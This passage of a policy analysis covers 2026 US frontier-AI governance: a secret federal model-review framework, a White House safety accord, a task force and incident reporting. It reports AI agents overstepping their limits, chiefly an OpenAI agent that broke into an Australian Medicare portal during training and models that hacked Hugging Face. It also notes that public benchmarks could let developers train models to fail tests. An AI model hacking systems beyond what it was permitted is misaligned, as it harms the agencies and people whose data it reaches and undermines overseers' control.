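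Other explanations are possible. A staged release is a sensible way to introduce a model with strong hacking abilities, because defenders can use the model to repair software before attackers have it. Anthropic had chosen to limit its earlier Mythos model this way months before Lutnick's first letter. OpenAI may also have expected a short delay to earn goodwill, whether or not it feared an order.

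A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in late June had even weaker grounds for a lawsuit than Legion did. OpenAI's public explanation would have shown that the government had asked for the limits, but officials are allowed to make such requests, and a judge would have needed evidence that they had threatened the company. Only OpenAI and the officials involved know what they said to each other, and OpenAI would need the same officials' cooperation for its next release.

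## The unpublished federal framework for reviewing models

When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the government had no finished procedure for reviewing new models. On June 2, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which required agencies to write one by August 1. They met the deadline, but the White House decided not to publish the procedure.

### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), jointly gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached it after consulting other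 officials, who may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order then describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

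The 30 days come before these partners get the model. The order doesn't limit the partners' head start, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than 30 days to release the model to ordinary customers.

An earlier draft asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Gizmodo's *Trump's AI Executive Order Will Reportedly Make Sharing Models With the Government* shows that a leaked version with the 90-day period already called the framework voluntary. The reduction from 90 days may be smaller than it looks, because the reports do not specify whether that period ended with release to partners or to the public.

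The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Just Security argued that the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorizing it, and that the order does not invoke one.

The disclaimer prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it does not stop them from using their other powers, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department relied on export law when it wrote to Anthropic ten days later, so the letter did not contradict the order's wording, though it may have gone against its spirit. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

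### What the companies saw

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official added that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified.

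The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia reviewed the text with officials in Washington and agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). They could not scan or photograph the text. According to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026), they have since relied largely on memory, so even a participant would find it hard to show that officials had departed from the terms.

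Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that a covered model is a closed one (its developer does not publish the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently defines neither phrase. In September, one source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified threshold may be more precise, but a developer without access to it has little guidance on which models are covered.

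During the government's review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. These restrictions could hinder a company that wants to use a new model in its own research. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

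The framework exempts open models, and its text reportedly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. The exemption covers the most capable Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. The exemption also covers any American developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights, although nobody can recall weights once they are public.

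Several practical questions were still open in September, including how a company should approach the government and who would review its model. A White House official told Axios that the government was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

### The government's reasons for withholding the text

Protect Democracy's lawsuit has produced little readable text. In mid-September the White House science office gave the group 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out except a few officials' names, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that ONCD then withheld everything it had found, including the framework, which the government's index lists as "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31.

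ONCD's main ground was that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) also argued that the order calls for secrecy only for the benchmark. But the official may have been speaking imprecisely, and the 2009 executive order on classification lets senior officials classify a document even after someone has requested it. A judge would then have to decide whether they did so properly.

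The other grounds look weaker. ONCD cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defenses. A procedure written by officials does not obviously fit. ONCD also cited Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and the President's communications. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption protects the advice that leads to a decision but generally not the policy an agency adopts.

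The President's communications get broader protection, but that protection also has limits. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington, in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State*, ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because officials had circulated it widely within the government. ONCD's framework went outside the government, to private companies, so if a court rejects the claim that the text is classified, the government could struggle to keep all seven pages secret.

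The only record the index cites on the government's legal authority is a May 24 draft of the executive order, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration announced on July 14 under the same order.

### The coalition letter

On September 9, 28 organizations asked President Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. The groups accepted that the government may have good reason to withhold some parts, but argued that it has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the standards, structure and operational details. They wrote that the government gets the first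 look at very powerful technology, and with it the power to deny or restrict the public's access.

They also said that sharing the text only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, although Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open models, sent staff to the August meetings.

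The leaked terms only partly support this complaint. The framework exempts open models and probably omits less advanced systems, so most small developers would avoid the cost of a review. They could still be at a disadvantage, because a growing company cannot tell when it will reach the threshold and, unlike the three leading labs, had no chance to edit the draft. Its customers may also lose out. According to the index, the trusted partners were derived from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. If the labs' own lists are the starting point, a hospital or software company that buys from a smaller developer might never be considered for early access to the strongest models.

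Finally, the groups argued that Congress needs the full text while it considers its own rules for frontier AI. This request is the easiest to meet, because officials could brief members on a classified document without publishing it. It is unclear whether they have done so. Some senators had already written to ask for information about the framework.

### Conner's case that this is licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, thinks the framework is voluntary "in name only". In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare on October 13, 2026, he calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system". He lists basic facts the public still doesn't know, such as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

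Conner makes this case more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models, deciding what standards they must meet, who may have them and when they may go on sale. The June letter showed companies what officials could do to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, a decision Sam Altman announced as "bad news". In July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but thinks that together they do.

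People with different politics had already reached the same conclusion. On June 26, a post in the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating an involuntary preapproval system. The journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Both wrote before the framework existed, so they relied on the government's conduct in June.

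The index supplies evidence that Conner did not have. The 28 withheld messages that told labs which partners had clearance are dated from June 25 to September 17. Officials were therefore clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework and continued for about seven weeks afterwards. The index does not show whether officials ever rejected a partner that a lab wanted.

Conner's opponents can reply that a license is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Neither the order nor the leaked terms make it illegal to release a model without a review, and the 28 messages concern early access, not the public launch. The Congressional Research Service had the opposite worry, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. Whether the framework is too weak or too strong depends on whether a company could safely refuse, and no developer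 is publicly known to have tried.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he is concerned that nobody can check how officials use their discretion. In his hypothetical examples, officials let the Republican National Committee have a new model before an election but refuse the Democrats, or delay a rival of a company in which the President's family has invested. He gives no evidence that either has happened. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

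### Would a court treat the framework as a rule?

A challenger would first need a decision by an agency, not by the President. The order assigned the framework's design to departments that are clearly agencies. But the White House seems to have played a large part, since ONCD received the customer lists and handled the records. If the President personally approved the text, the government could argue that the departments had only made recommendations. The public does not know who signed it.

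The challenger would then have to show that companies cannot really decline. In the OSHA case, the D.C. Circuit relied on a written threat to inspect every employer that stayed out, combined with demands that went beyond the law. The framework's demands also go beyond the law, because no statute requires a developer to hand over a model for 30 days or keep its own staff away from it. The leaked terms do not include a threat.

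Evidence of pressure has to come from other sources. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", and TechTarget doubted that the review would in practice be voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies. Both comments would apply to almost any dealings with a powerful customer. The June letter and the Commerce Department's later warning to companies that did not cooperate are better evidence because they connect refusal to a specific penalty.

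That evidence may not be enough in court, because the threat rests on the Commerce Department's export powers, which Congress exempted from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act. OSHA announced its offer and its threat in one document, which a court could strike down. Here the two are separate, so a court might find nothing coercive in the framework and have little power to examine the letter. The companies best placed to prove the connection between the framework and the letter have also agreed to take part, and most have reasons not to sue.

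### The military and foreign affairs exception

If a court decided that the framework was a rule, the government could still argue that it was exempt from notice and comment. Section 553 of the APA does not require those procedures "to the extent that" a military or foreign affairs function is involved. Courts have generally read this exception narrowly, asking whether the rule clearly and directly involves such a function.

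In *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the military exception to an Energy Department rule for civilian contractors who guarded a nuclear weapons site, because their work was close to a military function but was not one. For the foreign affairs exception, the same court has looked for evidence that public rulemaking would have definitely undesirable international consequences. It found none in 2018, when the government defended an asylum rule it had issued without prior comment.

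The classified benchmark would probably qualify for the exception, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and is testing for abilities that hostile governments could use in attacks. The rest of the framework is harder to fit. It governs when American companies release commercial products and which customers get them first, and the Treasury and the Homeland Security Department helped design it. The government could reply that early access helps defend the country against foreign hackers, but that argument would exempt almost any cybersecurity rule from public comment. Since the exception applies only "to the extent" that the function is involved, a court could exempt the benchmark from notice and comment without exempting the procedures around it.

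The exception also does not justify secrecy. It lifts the duty to consult the public before making a rule, but a separate part of the APA requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies. An agency may not penalize someone under a text it should have published unless that person actually knew its terms. To keep the framework unpublished, the government needs an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for classified material.

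### Which parts need to be secret

The NSA has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it published its test problems, developers could train a model to fail them and so avoid a review. Foreign intelligence services could learn which attack methods the agency considers most dangerous, and perhaps which ones it knows how to stop. Publishing the exact threshold would show developers how much ability they could add to a model before drawing officials' attention. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* criticizes the secrecy but accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle.

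These reasons do not apply equally to everything in the seven pages:

| Part | Case for secrecy | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Strong | The kinds of ability they test |
| Scope | Weak | The rule on open models; whether models used only inside a company count |
| Timing | Weak | When the 30 days start; whether changing a model restarts them; the longest partner stage |
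| Handling of models | Moderate, since details could help thieves | Which offices see a model and what they may use it for |
| Trusted partners | Moderate for names, weak for criteria | How officials choose them; whether foreign governments qualify |
| Appeals | Weak | Who hears an objection from a developer or a rejected partner |

Whether to publish the partners' names is the hardest question. A public list would reveal a lab's customers and could show attackers which organizations had a powerful new model to steal. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would reveal neither, and without them outsiders can't tell whether a rejected company failed a security test or lacked government connections. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls for publishing such criteria and for independent assessment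 of the models.

An appeal would be useful even if the benchmark stayed classified. A company could send employees with security clearances to argue that the NSA had misread a test result, and officials would not have to reveal the test to anyone else. No such procedure appears in any of the leaked accounts.

Officials may also want to avoid committing to terms they are still working out with companies. The questions left open in September suggest that the framework was unfinished in practice, and publishing it would make every later change visible and easier to challenge. But developers have to plan releases while the terms are unsettled, and those that missed the August meetings must do so without having read the terms.

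## The White House accord of September 2026

The White House kept its framework for reviewing models secret, but President Trump published his next agreement with AI companies on September 29, 2026, the day he signed it. He called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's term for AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The companies' promises are so general that it will be hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

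### Four steps and six companies

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking by models. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which models did something like this.

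Next, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls separately. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the White House pledges of 2023. Unlike a law, which would cover every developer that met its definition, the accord covers only the companies that sign it.

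NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit parent already had a safety committee that could halt a release, and Anthropic's policy already provided for external reviews of its risk reports.

It is unclear how long the negotiations took. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, links the push for safeguards to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's autonomous agents. The press was covering that incident by early August, at least seven weeks before the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted the list of principles, which suggests that the companies wrote much of the text.

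### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and explained, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also expected the companies to police each other. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, called the accord a statement of principles and said the commitments were voluntary.

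Companies already had reasons to avoid a disaster before they signed the accord. They can police each other only if they know what happens inside their rivals. Under the accord, each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, so Google would not normally learn that OpenAI's auditor had found a serious fault.

Nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who use AI for harm, but those agencies deal with crimes and foreign threats, not broken pledges. Duball noted that Trump did not mention the FTC, which could argue that a company had deceived its customers by falsely claiming to follow the accord. The accord might also indirectly help someone who sues after an accident, because courts often treat an industry's own standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The person would still have to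 prove that the company caused the harm.

Outsiders have no obvious way to challenge the accord in court, because the President is not an agency and companies can break their promises without penalty.

According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but the signatories committed to the steps whether or not that happens. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If Congress later adopted those standards, the public could comment on them only after six companies had settled the details.

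### The dates set in December

The accord gave no deadlines, but officials and the six companies agreed on some when they met on December 3, 2026, and the White House published them on X that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, gives the White House's wording.

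| Date | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's powers, and its independence from the people who build models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when the audit must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process and timeline for putting technical controls in place | When all of the controls must be working |
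| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company will learn its conclusions |

Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor might start work with nothing to measure a company against. The board committee could then meet in January with no audit to read. The companies may have wanted the auditors' advice on the standards, which would be sensible, but an auditor that helps write a standard is less independent of the company it judges.

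The auditor's job is also uncertain. Under the accord, someone is to assess whether the controls work, while the December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing the controls means examining the company's procedures and records, whereas monitoring safety could mean testing the models themselves. A small group of researchers might be good at testing models but have no experience of auditing a large company.

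The deadlines do not require a company to publish its auditor's report or give it to the government. The White House did not announce what would happen to a company that missed a date. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has announced a plan, and perhaps whether it has named an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the audit.

The companies have had about three months from signing to hire an auditor and four months to write minimum standards. Once an agency has drafted a proposal, the usual rulemaking steps can take less time, but the agency would first have needed a statute that let it require audits. It is therefore fairer to compare the accord's timeline with the time Congress would take to pass that statute, which could be years.

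### The task force that oversees the accord

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as chair. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office in 2025; and Emil Michael, the defense under secretary. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the Vice President, the Defense and Treasury secretaries, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

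Michael and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who opposed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, now belong to the group overseeing the company's promises under the accord. Anthropic is still asking the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case against their department. The two officials know the company well, but Anthropic may find it awkward to tell them if it misses a deadline.

Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run the working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Cairncross's office withheld the review framework from Protect Democracy.

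The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027. By then the task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

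The public has learned about these meetings mainly from the White House. Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But the task force chooses whom to consult.

### Does the Federal Advisory Committee Act apply?

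Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to stop outsiders from shaping policy in private. The act requires an advisory committee with members from outside government to have a charter, a balanced membership, and open meetings and records. If the act covered the task force, the public could attend its discussions of the accord and read its papers, except those that officials could lawfully close or withhold.

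The act does not cover a group made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. Most of the task force's known members clearly fit that description, but Sacks may not, because he has left his post as AI adviser and may now advise the President from outside the government or only temporarily.

Even if Sacks is an outsider, a challenger would have to show that he has a vote in the group or, if it decides by consensus, a veto. The D.C. Circuit set that test in 2005 in *In re Cheney*, in which Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club alleged that energy executives had in effect been members of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy policy group. Sacks could therefore attend every meeting without bringing the task force under the act. So could the six companies, which in any case came to the December meeting to make commitments about their own conduct.

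The government might have a second defense. The act exempts committees that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets up or uses, if the director decides that national security prevents them from complying. Trump, not Clayton's office, created the task force, but Clayton could argue that his office uses it.

A dispute over another group shows how the act can be used when outsiders clearly take part. On September 30, Hegseth set up Project Meridian to recommend weapons and technologies for future wars. Its announced members include Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both lead defense contractors. The watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued on November 2. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that the Pentagon had ignored the act's requirements even though the project had already held at least two meetings. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory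 committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO said the department was trying to present the project as a contractor-like service, which did not match Hegseth's memo.

The AI task force can probably avoid these requirements by relying on officials. Part of its work may be more open, because it has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The council's members come mainly from outside government, and the act has long applied to it. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", while the working group separately handles the companies' compliance with the accord.

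The Freedom of Information Act may not help much either. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that a presidential task force of senior officials was not an "agency" that had to answer requests, because it had no substantial authority independent of the President. Requesters could still ask the FTC or the Pentagon for those agencies' records of the meetings.

### Audits that the law requires

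According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so the accord's signatories will have auditors at least a year earlier if they meet their December deadline. But the Illinois law will also cover large developers that never volunteered, requires an audit every year, and does not depend on who is President.

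Financial audits are an older comparison, and Clayton knows them well from chairing the SEC from 2017 to 2020. A listed American company also has internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The law specifies how these fit together, while the accord does not. Auditors follow public standards and may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit. A company must publicly file its audited accounts within 60 to 90 days of the end of its financial year, depending on its size. If it files late, the SEC can penalize it and its stock exchange can eventually remove its shares.

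Congress tightened these rules in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, and a board audit committee, but Andersen earned at least as much from consulting for Enron in 2000 as from auditing it. A company can have all the layers the accord describes and still hide serious problems. The value of an audit depends largely on who pays the auditor, what else the auditor sells and who can punish it for poor work, and the accord leaves these questions to the companies.

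Still, a strict AI audit law could come too early. Accountants had generations of experience before Congress wrote the 2002 rules, but nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier developer. A law passed now might require auditors to keep using weak tests. The accord lets six companies try different methods first. This would be more useful to lawmakers if the companies published what they learned.

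### Acting before Congress

The administration argues that outsiders would struggle to regulate AI well, and Trump told reporters that the models' complexity made it "very hard" for anyone to come in and examine them. He also said he would "never stifle" the technology's growth and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Vice President JD Vance made a similar case for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The complexity Trump described would also be a problem for the accord, which relies on outside auditors to understand the same models.

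Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". By that reasoning, a voluntary audit is better than none if Congress can't agree on a law. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei was more cautious, saying the risks were very real and the way to address them was "still under discussion".

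Critics think the companies have conflicting interests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. A company that delays a model to satisfy its auditor may lose customers to a rival that did not sign. A law binding both companies could remove some of that disadvantage.

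Critics also have reason to worry that the accord will make a law less likely. Legislators who dislike regulation and companies that have signed can both cite it as evidence that the companies are already acting. The 2023 pledges were supposed to be an interim step toward government action, yet more than three years later the White House was again asking companies for promises. That does not prove that the pledges delayed a federal law, because Congress might have failed to agree on one without them, and they did not stop Illinois from requiring audits.

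If Congress wrote the accord's general wording into a statute and overrode state laws, companies could face lighter duties than Illinois now plans to impose. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules. The public may learn more about the administration's intentions from the task force's February report, which must address how much of this work the federal government should do itself.

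## Private briefings and incident notices

None of the four steps in the White House accord requires a company to tell a government when one of its models causes harm. Companies tell officials about accidents and dangerous models by email, by phone or in meetings, but they mostly decide whom to tell and when. In 2026 OpenAI took almost 12 weeks to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website, while Anthropic warned US officials early about a model's hacking abilities. California law now requires companies to report some AI incidents, and New York law will from January 2027, but only if they are much more serious than the one in Australia.

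### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during internal training. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. The model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

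OpenAI did not notice for weeks that its agent had broken into an Australian portal. In July its models also hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed only after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted, according to people familiar with that investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident, but it did not yet know about the portal break-in five weeks earlier.

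The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to search billions of its past training and evaluation runs, and the search revealed the Medicare breach. The dates below come mainly from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

| Date in Australia | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 12 | 54 | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date |
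| September 10 | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| September 11 | 84 | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| September 15 | 88 | They confirm the weakness in the portal and tell the Signals Directorate |
| September 19 | 92 | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| September 22 | 95 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
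| September 24 | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public at the United Nations |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes a five-paragraph email in which OpenAI explained how its model had got into the portal and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

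OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A hasty notice can be wrong, and it might have needlessly alarmed people about their medical records. But Services Australia could still confirm the weakness in its portal on September 15, so anyone else who found it could probably have used it while OpenAI investigated. A short warning in August would have let the agency repair the portal, and OpenAI could have sent the details later.

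Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

### Australia's response

Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026) and told Altman he was disappointed. OpenAI apologized for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised money for cyber defenses and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). Albanese then said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason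 Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers.

Australia had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic earlier in 2026, under which the company was to share findings about new capabilities and risks with the AI Safety Institute. It is unclear whether OpenAI had made a similar promise. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the government's review of the breach mentions no such agreement. Under those terms, the reviewers were to consider what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offenses and penalties were adequate.

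The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10. Albanese spoke of "mandatory" safeguards, including reports of security breaches, independent checks of frontier models and a new safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). But the third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another recommendation concerns options for a criminal offense of failing to prevent such an incident. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so for now a company in OpenAI's position could largely choose when to report.

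The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public cannot read the reviewers' explanation of why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Most of what is known about those nine days comes from the emails and texts, which the government released after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

A legal deadline would not guarantee prompt reports. Between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia handled only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to an audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. But auditors could measure the delays because there was a deadline.

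### The early warning about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because the model was so good at hacking, the company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organizations to find and repair flaws in important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said at the time that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model that month.

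This was a much better warning than Australia's because officials learned of the danger before the model was widely available. US intelligence agencies also worked with Anthropic to test the government's defenses. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that an anonymous official said Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive computer systems.

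Other agencies got less. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, received full access to Mythos Preview only around June 10, about two months after the announcement. The White House had still not told it clearly how to use the model, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found that technology leaders at other agencies also lacked clear instructions on how to get the model or use it on their networks. The White House was at least partly responsible for the confusion, so an earlier notice from Anthropic would not necessarily have prevented it.

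It is also unclear which other governments Anthropic briefed, and what it told them. The AI researcher Toby Walsh complained that no banks in Europe or Australia had received a powerful American model, apparently Mythos Preview, and so had no help in fixing their systems (SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*). But Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies in an advisory that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix long-neglected basics first (iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). Even so, agencies can plan better if they know what attackers may soon be able to do.

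The public learned of the classified tests almost by accident, when Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11 that Mythos had taken only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner's source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. Twelve days later, the anonymous official said that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time.

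The two accounts describe very different dangers. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so voters and any members of Congress who had not been briefed had to choose between a senator's memory of a conversation and an unnamed source. The Associated Press also reported a letter in which more than 100 security experts and executives, arguing against the June export controls, said the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Without the test results, outsiders could not tell how far the government's experience contradicted that claim.

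### What a briefing leaves out

Warner's remark shows why a written record matters. If Rudd had given Congress a short written summary, Warner could have quoted it and the NSA could have released an unclassified version. Marles's meeting with Altman has the same weakness, since the public has only Marles's account of what Altman left out. OpenAI's email was late and went to the wrong place, but parliament could later obtain it and see what the company said and when.

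A company that sends a private notice also has no duty to correct it. OpenAI's email described what the company knew on September 10. If OpenAI had later found that the agent copied patients' records, its promise to help Australia would have been a reason to say so, but a voluntary notice did not require it to. Officials who repeat a briefing inaccurately have no duty to correct the public account either.

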